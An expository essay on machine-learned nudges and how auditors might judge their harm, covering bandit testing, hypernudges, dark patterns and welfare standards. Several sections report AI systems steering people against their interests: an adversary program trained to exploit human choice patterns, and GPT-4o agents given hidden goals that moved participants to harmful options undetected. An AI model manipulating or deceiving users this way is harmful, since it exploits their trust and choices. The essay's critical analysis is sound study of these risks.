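# Nudges Chosen by Machine Learning: How to Tell Whether They Harm the People They Steer

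## Nudges, welfare and automated testing

A nudge is a feature of the way an organisation presents a choice that predictably changes what people do, without removing any option or changing its cost much. Examples include a pre-ticked box, the order of dishes in a canteen and the wording of a tax reminder. A designer who thinks of such a feature can usually explain what it is for. Governments and companies now also use software to choose nudges. The software shows different versions of a page or message to different people, counts how many do what the operator hopes for, and keeps the version with the highest count. The result is a machine-learned nudge, which a system selected, and sometimes also wrote, because it scored well against a measured target. The count may give no evidence of whether the nudge did people any good. Finding that out requires an audit, a structured check of the system's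 effects against a stated standard, by the operator or an outsider.

### What counts as a nudge

The vocabulary comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices differ from those of the perfectly rational agent in older economic models. Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a person: their order and wording, the timing of the question, the effort each answer takes, and the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) includes features that people don't notice as well as those they do, and calls the person who creates the environment a "choice architect". With automated testing, a given feature may have no choice architect, because engineers built the system and managers set its target, but none of them decided, for example, where a box should go.

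The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the standard definition of a nudge in a 2008 book. It sets three conditions: the intervention must not forbid any option, it must not significantly change people's economic incentives, and people must be able to avoid it easily and cheaply. Placing fruit at eye level qualifies as a nudge. A ban on crisps fails the first condition, and a heavy tax on them fails the second.

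*A review of nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) finds difficulties with all three. The rule against forbidding options does not cover adding them, and an added option can steer people too. In one well-known experiment, subjects chose between an online subscription to a journal at $59, a print subscription at $125, and both together, also at $125. Print alone is plainly worse than the bundle at the same price, yet more people chose the bundle when print alone was offered than when it was not. The condition about economic incentives leaves out time, embarrassment and threats, although Thaler and Sunstein add in a footnote that any cognitive costs must be low.

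Auditors have the most trouble with the condition that a nudge be easy to avoid, which assumes that people notice the influence and have a firm enough preference to resist it. Congiu and Moscati doubt that the typical citizen has a clear preference about how to allocate a pension fund, which may explain why people tend to adopt whatever allocation is suggested on the form. They also ask how transparent a nudge is, meaning whether the person knows that it exists, how it works and what it is for. A "look right" sign on a London street is transparent, but the order of food in a canteen is not transparent to most diners. A machine-learned nudge can be even less transparent, because its operator may not know how it works either.

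None of the three conditions mentions who gains. Congiu and Moscati therefore sort nudges by beneficiary:

- pro-self nudges aim to benefit the person, as when a default raises a worker's retirement savings;
- pro-social nudges aim to benefit society, as when a letter tells tax debtors that their peers pay on time;
- commercial nudges mainly benefit the nudger, though the customer may gain as well, as when a shop steers buyers to a costly refrigerator that cuts their electricity bills.

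Congiu and Moscati would withhold the word "nudge" from a technique that benefits only the nudger. That is a reasonable way to keep sharp marketing out of public policy, but it is awkward in an audit, because the auditor would have to know who gains before knowing what to call the technique. The original definition is more useful here because under it a nudge can leave people worse off. Their classification also needs an adjustment. It defines the first two types by aim, but a feature that a system kept because it scored well has no aim of its own, so the auditor has to use evidence about its effects to identify who benefits.

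Those effects matter for a person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. Accounts of welfare differ, so an auditor must state which one the audit uses.

### How a system tests its way to a design

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on a live page or message. The operator prepares two variants, shows each visitor one of them at random, and compares the two groups on a chosen measure, such as the share who press a button. Because the assignment is random, a gap too large to be luck must come from the difference between the variants. In the simplest form of the test, the split stays fixed until the end, when a person reads the result and decides which variant to use.

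A bandit algorithm shifts traffic towards the better-scoring variants while the test is still running. It is named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler faces a similar problem in working out which of several machines pays best. Kasy (2024) describes the setup in *The Political Economy of AI*. Visitors arrive one after another. For visitor *i* the algorithm picks a variant, then observes an outcome *Y*ᵢ, which might be 1 for a click and 0 for none. The goal is to make the average outcome over *T* visitors, (*Y*₁ + … + *Y*_T) / *T*, as large as possible. A good algorithm balances exploiting what it has already learned, by showing the current favourite, with exploring, by showing another variant in case that one turns out better.

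In an invented example, a library tests two wordings of a loan renewal reminder on batches of 200 readers. Unknown to the library, 20% of readers renew after wording A and 25% after wording B. Its software uses Thompson sampling, a common bandit method that gives each variant a share of the traffic equal to the current probability that it is the best. The first batch is split evenly, and for simplicity the results in every batch match the true rates as closely as whole numbers allow.

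| Batch | Readers sent A | Readers sent B | Renewals from A | Renewals from B | Probability that B is better, after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 25 | about 80% |
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 8 | 40 | about 87% |
| 3 | 26 | 174 | 5 | 44 | about 91% |

The first batch produces 25 renewals against 20, a difference that could easily be luck, but four-fifths of the next batch still gets wording B. By the end the library has 142 renewals, compared with about 135 if it had split readers evenly. The two wordings are harder to compare afterwards, however, because only 66 of the last 400 readers saw A.

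With personalisation, the system uses features such as age, device or past behaviour to learn which variant scores best with which kind of person, rather than looking for one best variant for everyone. The usual tool is the contextual bandit, which Kasy describes as learning a targeting rule, a function that takes a person's features and returns the variant to show. An auditor may then have no single winning page to examine, because the rule produces different pages for different people.

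Commercial systems already apply this to many features at once. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) describes one that sets the content, timing, frequency and wording of a company's e-mails, push notifications and in-app messages. It uses Thompson sampling to increase incremental engagement, which is the activity a message causes beyond what the user would have done anyway. The operator can set this target for any step it wants users to take.

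The same method also serves public purposes. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) reanalyses a contextual-bandit experiment by Offer-Westort and colleagues on 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. The experiment compared eight conditions, including a control, a prompt about accuracy, a pledge, a training video and a set of tips from Facebook, to find which most reduced the sharing of misinformation. The original study found the accuracy prompt and the Facebook tips most effective. The reanalysis tests when there is enough data to rule out each condition as the best. An exercise in suppressing emotion is ruled out after about 4,000 observations, a prompt to deliberate after 11,000 and the control after 13,000. The only conditions never ruled out are the accuracy prompt, the Facebook tips and the pledge. An operator who had to keep just one would not have had enough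 data to tell which of these three was best, even with more than 15,000 people.

It is harder to establish how far public bodies let such systems run on live services. The OECD's *AI in Government* reports that AI tools are driving behavioural research and outcomes across government, and warns of unfair, manipulative or exclusionary results. Some of this work does not involve testing on the public. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, describes a tool that tries out government messages on AI personas, which are simulated readers, so that officers can spot problems before release. Its opening example is a British stay-at-home poster from January 2021. The drawings showed women teaching, cleaning and minding children while the only man sat on a sofa, and the public took away a message about gender roles. People can put a feature into a design without meaning to.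 An automated system does so routinely and keeps the features that raise its score, which can pull the design away from people's interests.

In practice, adaptive experiments, of which bandits are the best-known kind, raise whatever outcome the experimenter has chosen to score. In a clinical trial that may be survival, which is close to welfare on almost any account, but on a web page it may be clicks. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026), a paper in econometrics, describes them as a common way to optimise "a measure of welfare", but that wording can mislead when the outcome is something like clicks.

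### Three ways a target can be opaque

The target is the quantity the system is built to raise, whether or not anyone discloses it. Kasy starts from the premise that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective while the people it affects have many different objectives, so its choices almost always create winners and losers. An auditor therefore needs to know the target early, but three obstacles can prevent this.

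The operator may not disclose the system's target, even though somebody could state it in a sentence. A company may regard the target as a trade secret, and a public body may never have published it, or may have left it in a supplier's configuration file that no official has read.

An operator may also disclose the target when nobody can read the rule that the system learned for reaching it. An agency might truthfully announce that its software maximises replies to a letter. If the software picks among thousands of combinations of wording and timing using dozens of personal features, a citizen cannot learn from that announcement why her letter came on a Friday evening with a red border. Even where the rule is short ("show everyone page B"), nobody may know why page B works.

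The remaining possibility is that people mistake the operator's stated aim for what the system measures, which can happen even when the system is simple and nothing is kept secret. For example, a health service says that it wants patients to get treatment sooner, but its system counts booked appointments. Booked appointments are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Patients who book and never attend raise the score without getting treatment. The staff may sincerely believe that they have disclosed the system's target when they have only published the service's aim.

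An older and widely used scheme, from *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Secrecy corresponds to the undisclosed target, and algorithmic complexity to the unreadable rule. Illiteracy concerns what the reader can understand. A gap between aim and measure is a further problem, which an expert with full access to the code could miss by never asking what the operator had promised. A system can have a secret target, an unreadable rule and a misleading mission statement all at once.

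### An invented case: the pension page

In an invented case, a pension agency runs a web page where workers can join a voluntary savings scheme. Of every 1,000 people who open the page, 400 complete their enrolment. The agency's published aim is to help more people retire with enough money. It lets an automated system vary the page, and staff approve a list of what the system may change, including the wording, the order of the blocks of text and the starting state of each field. The system scores one point for a completed enrolment and nothing for any other outcome.

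The completion rate rises from 40% to 52%, and the system settles on a winning page that differs from the old one in two notable ways. The contribution field, once empty, now opens with an amount already selected. A notice that explains the scheme's fees and suggests that people with expensive loans consider paying those off first has moved from above the enrolment button to below it. Nobody at the agency ordered either change, but both were within what the staff had allowed, and the system kept them because pages with them brought in more enrolments.

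Each change looks like a nudge on the standard definition, because workers can still pick another amount or none, they can still read the notice, and no price has changed. It is less clear whether the changes are easy to avoid. A worker with no settled view about how much to save has little basis for questioning the amount on the screen, and a worker who presses the button before scrolling down does not know that there was a notice to read. As for opacity, the agency has been open about its aim, but the system measures completed enrolments, which do not show whether workers will have enough money in retirement.

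The rise in the completion rate from 40% to 52%, or 120 more enrolments per 1,000 visitors, does not show whether the workers are better off. Some of the additional enrollees may have meant to join for years and given up each time at an empty box, in which case the new page has helped them. Others may be paying high interest on a credit card and would have stopped had they seen the notice in time. Each enrolment counts the same in the completion rate, whichever group it comes from. Workers who would have enrolled on the old page also see the pre-selected amount, and some will now save more or less than they would have typed in themselves. The completion rate does not capture this change because each of these workers counts as one enrolment on either page.

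## How automated testing arrives at harmful nudges

The pension agency's software arrived at its winning page by repeating a short cycle, which does not seek out harmful designs but has no step to remove them.

### The loop, step by step

In choice architecture at its simplest, a person picks from the available designs the one she expects to work best for some purpose. She may be choosing what to steer people towards, such as a particular pension contribution, or how to steer them, for example with a default or a remark about what other people do. Picking a design takes only a forecast of how well each one will do, whereas inventing one takes imagination. Software can make that forecast from past responses without explaining why people respond as they do.

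An automated system makes the selection in a loop:

1. Staff assemble a set of variants, either by writing whole pages or by approving parts for the software to combine.
2. They choose a target and tie it to something the software can record, such as a completed form.
3. A rule allocates visitors to variants. It may split them evenly or, with a bandit algorithm, favour the variants that are ahead.
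4. Each response comes back as a number, and the software updates its estimate of how well that variant scores.
5. Weak variants drop out, new ones come in, often modelled on the leaders, and the loop starts again.

The software can have far more variants to choose from than the staff realise. In an invented example, a charity approves six headings, five suggested donations, four positions for a notice about costs and three labels for the button. The staff have read 18 items, but the software can assemble 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 different pages from them, and may choose one that nobody at the charity has seen in full.

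Let *s*(*v*) be the score of variant *v* and *w*(*v*) its effect on the welfare of the people who see it. The system selects the variant with the highest *s*(*v*) without using *w*(*v*), so whether the winner benefits people depends on how the two quantities are related across the variants. Some pages raise enrolment because they are easier to understand, which also benefits visitors, while others raise it by making a drawback harder to notice. The software cannot distinguish between them because a completed form counts the same in either case. Adding variants usually raises the best score, but it also makes it more likely that at least one page gets its score by harming visitors.

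The software selected the winning page, but the pension agency's staff shaped the result. They decided where to run the software, set its target, listed what it could change and chose the data it learned from.

### Adjustment to each person

The loop described so far searches for one good page. With personalisation, it can run separately for each visitor and never finish. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) uses that name for nudges that software keeps readjusting with data about the person and about everyone else. Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation function in Google Maps. Both leave the driver free to do something else. The hump is the same for every vehicle, so it also slows an ambulance. If a driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, the software works out a new one from the car's current position and the traffic at that moment.

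Yeung describes data flowing in three directions. The system refines the choices it offers a person in response to that person's behaviour and surroundings. It sends data back to the operator, who can store them and use them for other purposes. It also adjusts what each person sees in response to trends across the whole population. One change to the system can reach millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

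Continuous adjustment does no harm by itself. Google Maps is useful because its target, a quick arrival, is close to what most drivers want. Yeung's other main example, Google's search engine, is more troubling because she argues that its ranking steers users towards greater use of Google's own services. Users could look at all of the hundreds of thousands of pages a search engine ranks, but they rarely go beyond the first page or two of results. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, likewise observes that algorithms increasingly determine the set of options people choose from.

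Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but she infers this from how they work rather than measuring it. There is some experimental evidence that persuasion works better when it fits the person. Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* describes a study in which several hundred people filled in a questionnaire about the kinds of persuasion that work on them, then received text messages while they tried to snack less. Those whose messages matched their profile cut down more than any other group. The messages in this study promoted a goal the participants shared.

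Adjusting nudges to each person also makes it harder to meet the condition that a nudge be easy to avoid. People can avoid a poster's influence by ignoring it, but ignoring a personalised message gives the system data for choosing the next one.

### A program trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system of this kind and measured its effect on people. Participants chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. After each choice they saw a smiley face, worth one US cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, a program set which squares would pay. It was designed to make the participant choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Over 100 trials it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply reward the target and never the other.

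Training the program on live participants would have taken far too long, so the researchers first built a stand-in for them. They fitted a recurrent neural network, a model that carries a memory of earlier steps, to the choices 484 people had made in an ordinary version of the task. On each trial, the network took in the last choice and its result and gave a probability for each possible next choice. Training minimized *L* = −Σ log *π*(*a*), where *π*(*a*) is the probability the network gave to a person's actual choice *a*, and the sum runs over every person and trial. *L* is smaller when the network gives higher probabilities to the choices people made.

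The researchers then froze the network and trained a second program, which they call the adversary, to steer it. The adversary learned by trial and error, earning a point each time the simulated person chose the target. On every trial, it received the network's summary of the person's history and chose whether to put a reward on both squares, neither square, only the target or only the other square.

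When 157 new people played against the trained adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an even split. The simulated person chose it 76.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the gap may come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and the people in the test.

In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the person had settled on the target, it started to "burn" the other square's rewards by placing them on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square, and so would never see them. It now rewarded the target only now and then, and saved the remaining rewards for when the person strayed. One simulated person tended to go back to the target after trying the other square without success. The adversary put a reward on the other square on the trial right after each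 such attempt, when the person had just left it.

The rule of 25 rewards each did little to protect participants, because it governed what the program assigned, not what people saw. Many safeguards on web pages have the same weakness. The pension page still includes the full fee notice, but many workers reach it only after they have enrolled.

The tactics were specific to people. Dezfouli and his co-authors also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, and it steered that algorithm to the target on 73.4% of trials. The adversary developed for humans steered the same algorithm to the target on only 55.2% of trials, and the one developed for the algorithm steered the simulated humans there on 58.1%. The system found exploitable regularities in the records of ordinary choices without anyone programming in a list of cognitive biases.

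The experiment with the squares goes beyond nudging, since the program controlled the payoffs. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to choice architecture because the program could change only the order of events. Participants pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on 10% of 350 trials. The researchers trained their model on 770 people and tested the resulting order on 139. These participants made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order, an increase of nearly a quarter. The program had moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but had not bunched them so tightly that people would become alert again. It had no information about individual participants, so an audit that looks only at personalised features could miss an effect like this.

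The paper's last experiment used the same method with a different target. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The experimenter tripled the investment and passed it to the program, which chose how much to send back. The researchers trained one version of the program to earn as much as possible and another to make both sides' total earnings as equal as possible. The profit-seeking version repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than the fair version. The fair version repaid more, drew larger investments as the rounds went on, and left a smaller gap between the two sides. When a participant invested 10 units, for instance, it returned about 30% of the tripled sum, which left each side with roughly 20. Both versions built trust early,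 so an observer of the first few rounds might have had trouble telling them apart.

These results are narrow, because participants had no reason to care which square they pressed, answered dozens or hundreds of questions in one sitting, and had only a cent or so at stake each time. A worker deciding about a pension makes one or two choices and may ask a friend first. The method also relies on a model that predicts people well in situations missing from its training data. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and tried to limit it by keeping the network small. But a large company has records of far more than 484 people and can keep collecting more while the system runs.

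### Deception that nobody intended

Dezfouli and his co-authors set out to build an adversary. *Deception by Design*, Willis's law-journal article on automated marketing, argues that a business can create one unintentionally. Her subject overlaps with dark patterns, interface designs that get people to do what they would not do if informed and unhurried. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan 2020) traces these designs to a combination of three older trends: deceptive practices in retail, nudging in research and public policy, and growth hacking, in which designers use rapid testing to win users. Willis examines what happens when the testing is automated. Algorithms now design advertisements, sales pages and cancellation processes, and businesses program them to raise profit. She concludes that when deceiving customers is profitable, algorithms that optimise for profit alone "will inevitably engage in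 deception".

A hypothetical gym tests two price lines on its website. "£30 a month, 12-month minimum" brings 50 sales per 1,000 visitors, while "£30 a month", with the minimum term further down, brings 65. The 15 extra buyers all believe they can leave whenever they like and would not have joined otherwise. The software compares the sales and keeps the shorter line. No one at the gym wrote a false sentence, and the person who drafted the shorter line may only have wanted a tidy page.

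Willis's conclusion that testing "inevitably" arrives at deception follows almost by definition if three conditions hold. The set of variants must contain a misleading one, or the system must be able to produce one. Deception must raise the score by enough for the test to detect it. And no rule may exclude the misleading variant on other grounds. The dispute is over how often deception raises the score.

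Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, gives reasons to think that automated testing often doesn't arrive at harmful nudges, though he is writing about dark patterns in general and not answering Willis. He argues that companies compete on design and that customers leave products that are unpleasant to use. Google banned advertisers who used pop-under windows, and most browsers now let people block pop-ups. The worst practices almost certainly break consumer law already. He also found little evidence in 2020 of how much harm dark patterns do, and he warns that an apparent trick may be an accident, such as a default that suited a product's first users but not its later ones.

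For the gym, this would mean that the 15 extra buyers cost more than they bring in. Each of them pays £360 over the year. If all 15 discover the minimum term and get their money back, both price lines end up with 50 paying members, but the shorter one has also produced 15 refunds and some bad reviews. The software will then favour the longer, honest line, provided it counts those costs. If it scores sales on the day of purchase, a refund in March cannot affect a choice it made in January. A company can therefore end up with a deceptive page that loses it money, a worse outcome than the one Willis describes. Including refunds and renewals in the score could partly fix this, because customers' later regrets would then have some influence over the page.

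Reputation also works only when people can tell who misled them. In *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior*, participants chose whether to take cards on the advice of honest and dishonest advisers, and they gave less weight to the dishonest ones. But the advice was plainly right or wrong on every trial, which the researchers admit may not be very realistic. Everybody notices a pop-up, just as participants could see when advice was wrong, but a buyer who never learns that a cheaper plan existed has no reason to distrust the seller.

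Competition can even reward dishonesty. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) used game theory to analyse two advisers competing for one client. They found that an adviser gains most by telling the truth while the client favours him and by exaggerating or lying while the client ignores him. An ignored adviser who repeats what his rival says gives the client no reason to switch. If he makes a bold claim instead, he can win the client over if it proves right, and he loses little if it proves wrong because the client was not relying on him. Kurvers's summary of the research, *How to sway voters*, counts seven experiments in which an adviser who followed this strategy beat an honest one. It worked on individuals, on pairs who could talk to each other and on groups that decided by majority. People also tend towards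 this strategy without being told to use it. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, participants who played advisers overstated their confidence in general, and did so more when the client was ignoring them.

A contextual bandit could arrive at the same strategy by counting responses. If people who have ignored a shop's last five e-mails respond slightly more often to an exaggerated one, the software will send exaggerated e-mails to them and plain ones to loyal customers. The loyal customers, who are the most likely to complain on the shop's behalf or vouch for it, will then see nothing wrong. The adviser experiments show that the incentive exists in a game with two rivals, but they do not measure how often marketing software uses this strategy.

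Evidence from an experimental market for medical treatment is more mixed. In *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand*, physicians set prices and could treat patients honestly, overtreat them or undertreat them. They treated patients honestly 69.5% of the time in one of the monopoly conditions, 61.9% under competition and 54.6% under intense competition. Yet more patients received honest treatment in total, because competition drew more of them into the market. Hurwitz is right that competition can leave customers better off overall, but it does not guarantee each customer a more honest seller.

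Two of Hurwitz's other points need qualifying when a system tests its own designs. He shows that the effects of design are hard to predict. Calorie counts on menus, for example, can lead some people on low incomes to order more calories, because they use the figures to get the most food for their money. Testing removes much of this uncertainty for the operator, who learns which page raises the score, but the effect on welfare remains as uncertain as before. Hurwitz also suggests that dark patterns work least well when the stakes are high, since mortgage disclosures barely change how people borrow. But the failure of a warning to help borrowers is poor evidence that they would resist a harmful nudge. Pension choices also have high stakes, and people still tend to accept the allocation that the form suggests.

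Willis agrees that the law already forbids deception, but thinks that thousands of personalised and constantly changing pages make a breach very hard to prove.

### Variants written by language models

When people write the variants, an automated test can select nothing worse than what someone drafted or allowed. Deceptive Design's 2023 chapter describes advertising tools from Facebook and Google that automatically pick the winning advertisement from candidates a person supplies. It then imagines a system that writes its own text, publishes its own pages and keeps improving them from the results. The chapter argues that such a system would reproduce common dark patterns because its training data would come from websites full of them. A junior designer might ask for a cookie notice "that encourages opt-in" and receive a deceptive one. This is a forecast without measurements, but the step it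 depends on is now common, since a language model can draft hundreds of messages from one instruction.

When a model writes the messages, the set of variants is open-ended, and staff who used to approve sentences may now approve only the instruction that produces them. If the operator also feeds each round's best messages back to the model and asks for more like them, small exaggerations can build up. "Places are filling up" might become "few places left" and then "last chance today", with no single change large enough for a reviewer to notice. Training the model to refuse requests for false claims offers limited protection, because the operator can end up with false claims just by asking for messages like the previous winners and repeatedly selecting the ones that perform best.

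*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 participants on how easily language models can steer people once the models have such a goal. Each participant received three invented situations, either financial ones, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one that was best for the person described and three that were harmful in different ways. Among the products, for instance, one probably did not exist, one was too expensive, and one was cheap at first but tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again.

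The researchers made three agents by giving the language model GPT-4o different instructions. The neutral agent was told to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of scoring points, with 100 for moving the user to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. The third agent had the same goal and points, plus a list of established psychological tactics. All three received information about the participant's personality. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

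| Agent | Financial: switched to a harmful option | Financial: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one. That makes the gap 26.5 percentage points instead of 33.1, which is still large. The neutral agent's figures also show that well-intentioned instructions do not guarantee good advice. The researchers suspect the cause is bias in the underlying model.

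The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. A scored goal was enough, and the model came up with its own tactics. This matters for machine-learned nudges because operators supply a scored goal. But these agents were told to manipulate people, whereas a sales system is given only a count of sales, so the experiment cannot establish that ordinary testing would lead to the same conduct. The participants were also choosing for imaginary people, among products with no brand names, and the study used a single model that newer ones have since surpassed. The researchers screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to steer.

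Most participants did not notice anything wrong. In the financial situations, 86.8% of those who talked to the manipulative agent found it helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose agent also had a list of tactics and 97.5% of those with the neutral agent. People who think an adviser has helped them have no reason to go elsewhere, which weakens the argument from reputation. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, but some participants brought them up: 13.2% with the plain manipulative agent and 28.9% with the one that had the list. The tactics aroused more suspicion without moving more people to a harmful option. If an operator penalised its system for complaints, the system could learn to drop the recognisable tactics while still steering people.

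## Choosing a standard of harm before looking at the results

To judge whether a machine-learned nudge has harmed people, an auditor needs a standard of harm, which is a rule for deciding when a person is worse off. An auditor who picks the standard after seeing the results can justify almost any verdict. In an invented example, a budgeting app's software selects a message that gets users to move more money into savings. A few months later, most users say they are pleased, and their savings have grown, but more of them have overdrawn their accounts. An auditor could clear the app by judging it on satisfaction or savings, or condemn it by judging it on overdrafts, without misreporting any figures.

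An auditor who checks several measures may also find an improvement by luck. If a nudge has no effect and the auditor checks five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers guard against this by pre-registering a trial, which means recording what they will measure before they start. Lepenies and Małecka (2019), in *The Ethics of Behavioural Public Policy*, report that many of the larger government teams that test nudges already do this, but that these teams select their tools only for their effect on behaviour. A team can pre-register that it will count enrolments and report the count honestly without having a standard of harm.

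People who agree on the data can still reach opposite verdicts if they use different standards of harm. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, studied how employees of one firm responded to the default contribution in their retirement plan. The employees behaved as if leaving the default cost them something. If that cost is real, such as the mental effort of working out a better rate, then sparing employees the effort benefits them, and the best default is the one that the fewest leave. If they never thought about the matter, leaving the default would have cost them nothing, and the best policy gets them to make an active choice. Assuming that employees choose well when they make an active choice, that policy becomes the better one when the real part of the cost falls below 8% of the apparent cost, about $160 for the median employee. Goldin and Reck find it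 hard to conceive of a convincing test of how much of the cost is real, so somebody has to decide how much of it to count.

The pension agency's auditor faces the same question. The old page had an empty field, so every worker who enrolled had to choose an amount, whereas the new page fills one in.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". It is meant to stop designers from imposing their own idea of a good life. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) sorts cases into three groups. In many cases, people know what they want and the nudge helps them get it. Edna, a professor, wants to join her university's retirement plan but has not got around to it, and she is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Other people know they struggle with self-control, like the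 smoker who wants to quit and finally does because he cannot bear the pictures on the packet. The hard cases are those in which people have no settled preference or the nudge creates one. Mary is content with a cheap, basic health plan when that is the default, but she would also have been content with an expensive, comprehensive plan if that had been the default.

On the pension page, a worker who had long meant to join is like Edna, and one with no view about how much to save is more like Mary.

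The economist Robert Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that the standard mixes two ideas. One is that a person's judgements are the choices she would make with full information, full attention and complete self-control. Sugden objects that this gives no independent way to tell which choices are errors. He points out that Thaler and Sunstein do not identify specific mistakes in the reasoning of obese Americans, but infer from the obesity that there must be some. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, raises the related objection that Thaler and Sunstein measure flawed choices against a person's "purified" preferences, even though behavioural economics itself has found that people have no stable ranking of their options.

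On the other reading, the judgements are ones that people really hold but fail to act on. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that was spoiling his dinner guests' appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts such cases but thinks they are less common than many behavioural economists suppose. He imagines asking Jane, who is seriously overweight, why she picks cake over fruit in the cafeteria. She might admit she can't resist it. But she might also say that she loves sweet food and doesn't care to live to a great age, that she will eat better when she is older, or that the experts keep changing their advice. A dietician may think these other answers are mistaken, but Jane would not, so a nudge towards fruit does not obviously make her better off as judged by herself.

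Sunstein replied with a small survey. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, answered that the question set a very low threshold and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools for restraining themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers could press a "panic button" to lock themselves out for a fixed period, and about 3,000 accounts were locked this way each week, or roughly one for every 900 users. That count would miss any gambler who knows he has a problem but doesn't press the button.

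Sunstein concedes that when preferences are unsettled and people would be content either way, the standard cannot pick between two nudges. The designer must then ask about welfare directly or find out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. Sunstein maintains that the standard still rules out some designs, because people would dislike certain outcomes even after the nudge. Sugden doubts that judgements after a nudge are so stable. A patient who agrees to an operation because his doctor has stressed the benefits may, just before surgery, look at a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused.

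Sunstein's reply is more useful to an auditor than to a designer. A designer has to choose one page out of many, and the standard may not identify which one, but an auditor mainly needs to recognise pages that hurt people. If workers who kept the suggested amount later say it left them worse off, their regret is substantial evidence against the page, because the nudge had been pushing them to approve of that amount.

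### Choices, feelings and objective goods

A different approach relies on people's choices rather than their opinions. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that option *x* is better for a person than option *y* if, roughly, the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Suppose a worker saves £140 a month when the form suggests £140 and £200 when it suggests £200, but never chooses to save nothing. By this rule, both amounts are better for her than nothing, and neither is better than the other. The rule protects people from a meddling auditor because it never overrules their choices. However, it cannot be used to rank the two amounts that the default moved her between.

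Bernheim and Rangel allow an auditor to set aside choices that people made in poor conditions, for example without having seen the fees, and this can settle more cases. If the same worker always picks £140 once she has read the fees, £140 is better for her. The auditor must then say which conditions are good. Some answers are easy to defend, since a worker who believes that a scheme is free when it is not is mistaken by any standard.

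Others are much harder. Richard Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2023) discusses a worker who would keep saving £140 for retirement, but whom a nudge moves to £200. The extra £60 would bring her more happiness in retirement than it does now, but she cares far less about her retired self than about her present one. Under good conditions, she would choose £200 if that attitude is an error, but £140 if it is simply her view of her own life. Theorists disagree about how far a rational person may discount the future, so a standard of "informed choice" is incomplete until the auditor lists which ways of thinking count as errors.

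Judging harm by felt experience avoids having to work out what people would have chosen. On this account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it, and an auditor measures this by asking people at intervals how they feel. The method suits nudges with quick effects, such as notifications that keep people awake. It works poorly for pensions, because people give up money now for a benefit decades later, so a one-year study of mood would make almost any saving look harmful. It can also make a nudge look better than it is, since a soothing message may make someone in debt feel better without reducing the debt.

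Objective goods, such as health and solvency, count as good for a person whatever she thinks of them. An auditor can often check them in records, and a nudge cannot improve them merely by changing people's opinions. But somebody has to draw up the list, and it may overrule a choice that a person made knowingly. Judging by her answers, Jane may have knowingly given up some years of life for the pleasure of eating cake. The list is easiest to defend when it is short and holds things that people need for nearly any plan they might have. For example, few workers would knowingly leave an expensive loan unpaid to earn a lower return on savings.

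### The circularity problem

Any standard that relies on people's opinions risks being circular, because a nudge may change the preferences by which people later judge it. In Pettigrew's example, the government nudges a person who prefers to remain childless towards adopting. The person forms a strong bond with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge. This approval is weak evidence because the adoption produced it. Paul and Sunstein (2025) likewise conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy with either choice.

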